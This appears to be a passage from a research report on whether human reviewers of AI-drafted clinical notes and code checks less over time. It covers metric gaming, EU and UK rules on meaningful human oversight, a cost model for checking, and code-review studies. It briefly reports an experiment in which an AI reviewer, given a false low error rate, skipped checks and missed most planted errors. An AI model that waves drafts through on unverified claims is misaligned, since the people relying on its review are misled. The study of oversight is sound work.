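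The measures are most informative when nobody has a reason to manipulate them. Mitchell and colleagues name Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, as a risk of such monitoring. A doctor who knows that her manager counts unedited notes as unread can change a word in each. If the manager looks at review times, she can open a note, answer her email and then sign it. She can also open the medication list and close it without reading it.

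Needless rejections distort this calculation the most. Reviewer B, from the section on acceptance rates, challenges 3% of drafts, and 20% of her drafts contain errors. The ceiling on her catch rate, *R*/*q*, is therefore 15%, which is also her true catch rate. If she also starts rejecting 5% of the sound drafts, she challenges 7% of all drafts and the ceiling rises to 35%, even though she catches no more errors than before. The needless rejections also create extra work for her colleagues.

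Some of this is detectable. Applying the reading-speed limit to a whole session, as described earlier, exposes a doctor who leaves 20 notes open at once, and edits that replace one word with a synonym in every note stand out. But each new check gives people something else to imitate, and producing convincing records takes time they could have spent reading. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, as long as reviewers can't recognise them as planted, because the simplest way to find one is to read the draft.

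Targets can also lead people to skim. A doctor whose manager praises short review times has an incentive to stop checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and making sure the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from approving it.

This kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance. A log that shows whether a doctor opened a blood test before signing also shows when she took a break. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data for performance evaluation, and they leave open how best to balance that risk against the benefits. For reviewers who miss planted errors, they suggest a break, a change of task or retraining.

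Reporting results only for teams avoids many of these problems. Individuals have less reason to fake their records, and team results suit questions about workload because a coverage ratio below one is not any single doctor's fault. Teams also produce enough data for reliable estimates. But a team's average can hide one person who has stopped reading. In a team of 20 doctors with equal workloads who each skim 10% of drafts, one doctor could start skimming everything and raise the team's share to only 14.5%. The running total in the earlier chart would not build up, because its reference value is 15%.

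A reasonable compromise is to give managers the team's figures and show each doctor only her own. An independent auditor could see individual alarms, check a sample of the drafts behind them, and involve a manager only if the sample contained errors that the doctor should have caught. The hospital should set these rules before it collects the data and share them with its staff. In very small teams, reporting only team figures gives doctors little privacy, since everyone will know whose figures changed.

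### What official guidance asks organisations to record

Official guidance asks for meaningful oversight but is mostly vague about how to demonstrate it. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong), interpret outputs and override them. The article sets no minimum reading time or sampling rate. A company could give its reviewers these abilities and still have no evidence that they use them.

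Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the involvement must be active and not a token gesture or a rubber stamp. EU guidelines from 2018 take a similar position. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes them as saying that an organisation can't avoid the rules on solely automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having someone routinely apply automatic results without any actual influence on them.

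Drift could therefore change the legal status of a decision, even if the official procedure stayed the same. If an insurer's doctors stopped reading the claims they rejected, those rejections might count as solely automated decisions, which bring additional duties, such as letting people contest the outcome. These rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so they would apply more clearly to a refused insurance claim than to the wording of a visit note.

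The UK's detailed guidance is not yet settled. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is a draft from March 31 that will inform a later statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In a draft impact assessment of the guidance, ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator was collecting evidence on AI agents until that date, including on how to log their actions. On November 13, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

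The most specific list of things to record is EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), published in May. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, but other organisations could use much of it. Among other things, it asks whether an institution:

- defines indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate and how often people override the system, and reports them to management
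- records and analyses every override
- records how often reviewers disagree with one another
- sets a maximum workload for each shift
- regularly injects anomalies, where this is safe, and measures how accurately and quickly people respond
- audits a defined share of decision logs, for example 10%, covering different types of outcome
- reconsiders its oversight procedure whenever the system changes

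Several of these checklist items correspond to parts of the monitor. The workload limit is a capacity threshold, the injected anomalies are planted errors, and a change to the system is also a reason to recheck the baselines. The checklist has no item on how review times are distributed, so an institution could satisfy every item without noticing that a growing share of its approvals took 15 seconds.

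EDPS gives no target for overrides, and frequent ones are not a sign of success. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm is defective and should not go into use until the defect is fixed.

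## Whether less checking means lost vigilance or justified trust

Suppose a hospital has established that its doctors check AI drafts less than they did a year ago. They spend less time on each review, even after adjusting for the draft's length, and open fewer sources. The doctors may have stopped looking for errors because of fatigue, habit or overwork. Or the drafts may now contain so few errors that checking them as closely as before would waste time. The first explanation has some experimental support, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early in one. The second rests on an argument about how much checking is worth the time and effort.

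### When checking less is the right choice

Lijo sets out this argument as a calculation. A reviewer wants to minimise the total time a draft costs, including the time other people lose later if an error escapes. She checks for *V* minutes, and her chance of finding an error that is there, *s*(*V*), follows the detection curve from the section on time, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. An error she finds takes *R* minutes to repair, and one she misses costs *c* minutes later. The expected total is

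*V* + *q*·[*s*(*V*)·*R* + (1 − *s*(*V*))·*c*]

Early minutes of checking save the most, because the longer she searches without success, the less likely it is that there is anything to find. She should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute later. That happens at

*V*\* = κ·ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

If the draft error rate is below *q*†, even the first minute costs more than it saves, so she shouldn't check at all.

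In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error wastes ten hours. This makes *q*† about 0.85%.

| Draft error rate, *q* | Ideal checking time | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
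| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

If the drafts' error rate falls from 20% to 2%, the ideal checking time falls from about 16 minutes to about four, and no more errors escape than before. The reviewer searches until the chance of an undiscovered error in the draft falls to 0.85%, and better drafts start closer to that point. Her catch rate also falls, from 96% to 58%, even though she still checks for the ideal time.

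This result depends on the assumptions described earlier, such as a steady search, and also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, raises no false alarms and leaves no errors in the drafts she repairs. She must also count the time that other people lose. If she counted only 100 of the 600 minutes lost to each escaped error, she would check a draft with a 20% error rate for about six minutes instead of 16, and 5.6 errors per 100 drafts would escape instead of 0.85. That might be a sensible use of her own time, but patients would be worse off.

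The answer also depends heavily on the stakes. If an escaped error wasted 100 hours instead of ten, drafts with a 2% error rate would warrant about 16 minutes of checking, the same as drafts with a 20% error rate in the original example.

Lijo found that the exact rule also fails with detection curves of other shapes, where the number of escaped errors no longer stays level. If the reviewer stops at the first error she finds, better drafts lead to slightly more escaped errors. The share of drafts that go out with an error rises from 0.60% to 0.84% as the draft error rate falls from 30% to 2%.

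Checking can also get faster because errors have become easier to find. If a new screen showed the source beside each sentence and halved κ, the ideal review time for drafts with a 20% error rate would fall from 15.8 to 9.6 minutes, and half as many errors would escape. Review would be both shorter and better, even if the drafts had not improved.

### The same four minutes with ten times the errors

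A reviewer acts on the error rate she believes, which may be wrong. Here are two ways to arrive at four-minute reviews in Lijo's model:

| | Before | Drafts improve | Reviewer becomes overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| True draft error rate | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Error rate she believes | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Checking time | 15.8 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Catch rate | 96% | 58% | 58% |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | 8.5 | 8.5 | 85 |

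Checking time and catch rate are the same in the last two columns, so neither measure can show whether her trust is justified. The overconfident reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors make the total time 33.5 minutes higher. Too much distrust would waste less time, about seven minutes per draft if she believed the error rate was ten times as high as it was.

Lijo tested how a false belief affects AI reviewers, not people. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs, each with nine financial figures, and Lijo planted a wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the briefs and could look up the correct figures one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

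In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When they gave a false rate of 3%, it made an average of 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and missed nine of the 12 errors. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors only where it hadn't looked up the relevant figures. Adding a warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

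These results support the claim that overconfidence makes review faster and worse. They don't test whether escaped errors stay level as drafts improve, because looking up all nine figures caught every planted error. The reviewer also didn't cut back gradually. In 120 other reviews, where it knew the true error rate, it looked up either all nine figures or none 96% of the time. So a reviewer responding to the error rate can also produce a histogram with two peaks, which in a hospital might suggest that doctors had started skimming. It is unknown whether people would behave this way, and doctors rarely have an error rate or a cost per error to work from.

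An organisation needs a lot of evidence to justify no longer checking drafts. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *q*†, it needs about 3/*q*† audited drafts with no errors, or 352 in the example. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking those briefs was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, so skipping it would have been reasonable.

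A doctor who relies on her own experience has weaker evidence, because she sees only the errors she catches. To extend Lijo's example, suppose she at first correctly believes that 2% of drafts are wrong, and checks each for 4.3 minutes. She catches 58% of the errors, so the error rate appears to be 1.2%. If she adjusts to that figure, she checks for a minute and a half and finds errors in only 0.5% of drafts. This is below *q*†, so she stops checking, although 2% of the drafts are still wrong. This doesn't happen with a 20% error rate, because she catches nearly all the errors and her estimate settles at about 19%. She is therefore most likely to be misled when errors are rare but still common enough to justify checking.

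### Fewer objections from reviewers

The largest study of whether real reviewers check less with experience is *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which covers 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into ten stages and pooled all 11,429 reviews by stage.

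| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that growing backlogs and repeated good experiences led people to approve by reflex. The typical change was smaller than the table suggests. Individual approval rates rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points between the two halves, with 52% of people becoming more approving and 28% less.

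These approval rates are shares of reviews, not of pull requests. If a reviewer comments on a pull request twice and then approves it, one review in three is an approval. If better code needs only one round of comments, the share rises to one in two, even though the reviewer approves the pull request in both cases.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Calendar time:** A model fitted separately to 343 reviewers linked rising approval to the number of reviews a person had done, and hardly at all to the date. But both numbers only go up, so it is hard to separate their effects for one person.
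- **Size of the changes:** The median number of changed lines stayed about the same. Code of the same length can still contain fewer errors.
- **A single improving agent:** Among people who reviewed several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Codex, Copilot and Devin, at nine to ten percentage points. This makes an improvement in just one agent an unlikely cause, but all of them received updates in 2025.
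- **General leniency:** In the same projects, approval of agent-written changes rose from 30.7% of reviews in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had not become more lenient towards everyone, but better agents could produce the same pattern.

The study did not measure how good the agents' code was, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so the fall in change requests could reflect either lost vigilance or justified trust.

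Their main argument for habituation is that comments fell. They argue that if reviewers had come to trust the agents for good reason, approvals would have risen but reviewers would have inspected the code as thoroughly as before. In Lijo's model, however, a well-informed reviewer also inspects less when drafts improve. Comments can also fall when reviewers read just as closely, because someone who comments on every fault she finds will write 22% fewer comments if the code has 22% fewer faults. People whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56), but part of this is likely to be automatic, because an approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes.

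If the reviewers had stopped paying close attention, their remaining comments might have become vaguer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, looked for this in 10,104 inline comments by the same group of reviewers. They measured how varied and unpredictable the wording was, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether comments asked a question or proposed an action. Although the reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, none of these measures clearly declined. The average comment had 17.6 words at the first stage and 17.5 at the last.

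Yu and colleagues used numerical representations to compare the meaning of comments, and found that each person's later comments differed from the earlier ones by more than chance would explain. They suggest monitoring this difference as a sign of habituation, but people may have been commenting on different code. The difference also did little to help tell early comments from late ones. A classifier that used it scored 0.74 on a standard measure of accuracy (F1), while labelling every comment "late" would have scored 0.71. Changes in approval tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were, so the wording of comments seems unlikely to give an early warning.

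Researchers at a German eye hospital interpreted a similar fall in objections as a good sign. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026) followed 27 junior doctors, 11 of whom chose to keep using a tool that suggested sentence completions for discharge letters. A senior physician had to approve every letter and could send it back for revision. The average number of review rounds per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among doctors who used the tool, and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others. Since every letter needs at least one round, returns per 100 letters fell from 36 to 26 among users and from 27 to 23 among non-users.

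Heilmeyer and colleagues describe this as a lighter review burden with no loss of documentation standards. But returns would also have fallen if the senior physicians had read less carefully, perhaps because the letters were more fluent. The researchers accept that the number of rounds doesn't directly measure whether a letter is correct and may reflect a reviewer's preferences. The comparison group helps a little, because a general decline in strictness should have affected both groups. But the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the doctors who used the tool started with more returns, so they had more room to improve.

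### More review, by other counts

Other software records show the opposite trend. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of merged pull requests that had no human review. For agent-written requests, it fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the steady rate for human-written ones. They interpret this as an early willingness to merge agents' code unchecked, followed by a return to normal practice.

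Both trends could be real, although Agarwal and colleagues present theirs as the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found. The two studies cover mostly different months, and one measures whether anyone reviewed a change while the other measures what experienced reviewers decided when they did. Suppose reviewers used to examine half of all changes and catch 80% of the errors in them, which is 40% of all errors. If they now examine 86% of changes but catch only half the errors in them, they catch 43% of all errors, slightly more than before even though each review has become worse.

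The conclusion also depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent-written requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who asked the agent to write it. The corresponding share for human-written requests was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if she counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, since she didn't write the code but decided what it should do, and may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

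Commercial firms seem to have responded to coding agents with more review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using differences in when they did so. After adoption, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) gives figures from the paper's November version, which covers 655 firms. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

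This roughly matches Lijo's model, which predicts that when drafts get worse and reviewers know it, they check for longer and escaped errors stay about level. The evidence is imprecise, though, because logged review time may include periods when nobody was reading, and bug reports are a poor count of escaped errors. Woodruff points out that the study has no data on outages or other incidents. Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering may also be more disciplined than most. Still, after reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew a claim made a few days earlier that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it.

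The results from firms don't rule out habituation among individuals. Reviewers may be especially wary when agents first arrive and relax with experience. Yu and colleagues found that in January 2025 people approved agent-written changes less readily than human-written ones, which fits this explanation. A before-and-after comparison of firms could detect the initial caution but miss some of its later decline.

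### Reviewers who see no point in checking

People may also check less because they doubt that checking makes a difference. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five student conversations with an AI learning assistant each week and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

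The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. For most of the course it had none, because the lecturer wanted to assess its quality before letting it influence what students saw. One tutor eventually no longer wanted to read the conversations. In weekly meetings, the tutors discussed the task less and less as the course went on.

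In Lijo's terms, catching an error is worthwhile because repairing it leads to a smaller loss than missing it. A reviewer who believes an error will do the same harm whether or not she reports it has nothing to gain from checking, however bad the drafts are, so better information about the error rate wouldn't persuade her to check.

After two months, Faas and colleagues changed the interface and revised the assistant's instructions using the tutors' feedback. Tutors could now choose conversations by features such as length, and they liked being able to focus on the more interesting ones. Most reported feeling more competent, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. The conversations they chose may not be the ones with errors, just as the graders who preferred the answers that were most fun to check may not have picked the ones with errors.

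The study didn't measure how closely the tutors read or how many errors they caught, so it can't show that low motivation harmed their review. The tutors also read conversations after the students had seen the answers. This makes them more like a security analyst whose reports nobody seems to read than a doctor who corrects a note before it enters the record and can at least see that the correction took effect.

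### Observations that would separate the readings

An organisation can tell lost vigilance from justified trust if it measures errors as well as behaviour. The table shows what it should expect to find in each case.

| Observation | Drafts improved and trust followed | Reviewers overestimate the AI system | Reviewers are tired, overloaded or unmotivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft error rate in an audit | Falls | Little change | Little change |
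| Catch rate on planted errors | May fall | Falls | Falls |
| Escaped errors per draft | Level or lower | Rise | Rise |
| Catch rate on drafts by colleagues | Little change | Little change | Falls |

The draft error rate is the most useful measure to start with, and an organisation can often calculate it for past periods. If the software has kept the original drafts, auditors can check random samples from last year and this year without knowing which year each draft came from. Such an audit could have given Yu and colleagues the measure of code quality they lacked, because the pull requests and their histories are still on GitHub.

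The organisation can also use the audit to set a target for the catch rate. If it can tolerate errors in a share *e* of approved drafts, and a share *q* of drafts are wrong before review, reviewers need to catch at least 1 − *e*/*q* of the errors. With a tolerance of 0.85%, they need to catch 96% when 20% of drafts are wrong, but only 58% when 2% are. A fall in the catch rate on planted errors from 96% to 60% would be acceptable if the audit showed that the draft error rate had fallen to 2%, but alarming if that rate were still 20%.

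A drop in checking can reflect both justified trust and lost vigilance. Suppose the draft error rate has halved, from 20% to 10%, and reviewers have cut their checking time from 15.8 minutes to 4.3. The ideal time is now 12.3 minutes, so the better drafts justify less than a third of the cut. Escaped errors rise from 0.85 to 4.2 per 100 drafts, about five times as many, despite the lower draft error rate.

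Auditors have to examine approved drafts to measure escaped errors directly, and they need a larger sample to detect a smaller change. A tenfold rise from 0.85% to 8.5% would usually be obvious in a sample of 100, which would contain about eight or nine errors instead of about one. Detecting a doubling from 0.85% to 1.7% would take about 2,700 approved drafts from each period, using the same formula as for planted errors. Few organisations can audit that many, so most will have to estimate escaped errors from the draft error rate and the catch rate.

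Escaped errors can also stay low after people have stopped reading, because the drafts have improved. If an update then made the drafts worse, every new error would get through. An organisation whose reviewers have stopped reading needs to keep auditing the drafts themselves, since it can't rely on those reviewers to notice a decline.

Comparing reviews of AI-assisted drafts with reviews of colleagues' drafts can help separate excessive trust in AI from a general loss of attention. The senior physicians in Freiburg, for example, reviewed letters written with and without AI help. A hospital with a similar arrangement could plant comparable errors in both kinds of letter and sometimes hide which kind each one is. If reviewers start to catch fewer errors in both kinds, that suggests a problem with workload, fatigue or motivation. If they catch fewer only when they know that a letter involved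 AI, they are probably relying on the AI system. Yu and colleagues compared approval rates for agent-written and human-written code, but those rates can differ because the code itself differs.

Another test would be to tell reviewers the audited error rate, which is easy to do. Those who check less because they overestimate the AI system should check more once they learn that 20% of drafts are wrong. Those who lack time or see no point in checking probably won't. Lijo's AI reviewer responded strongly to the error rate in its instructions, but nobody has run the equivalent experiment on doctors or programmers at work.
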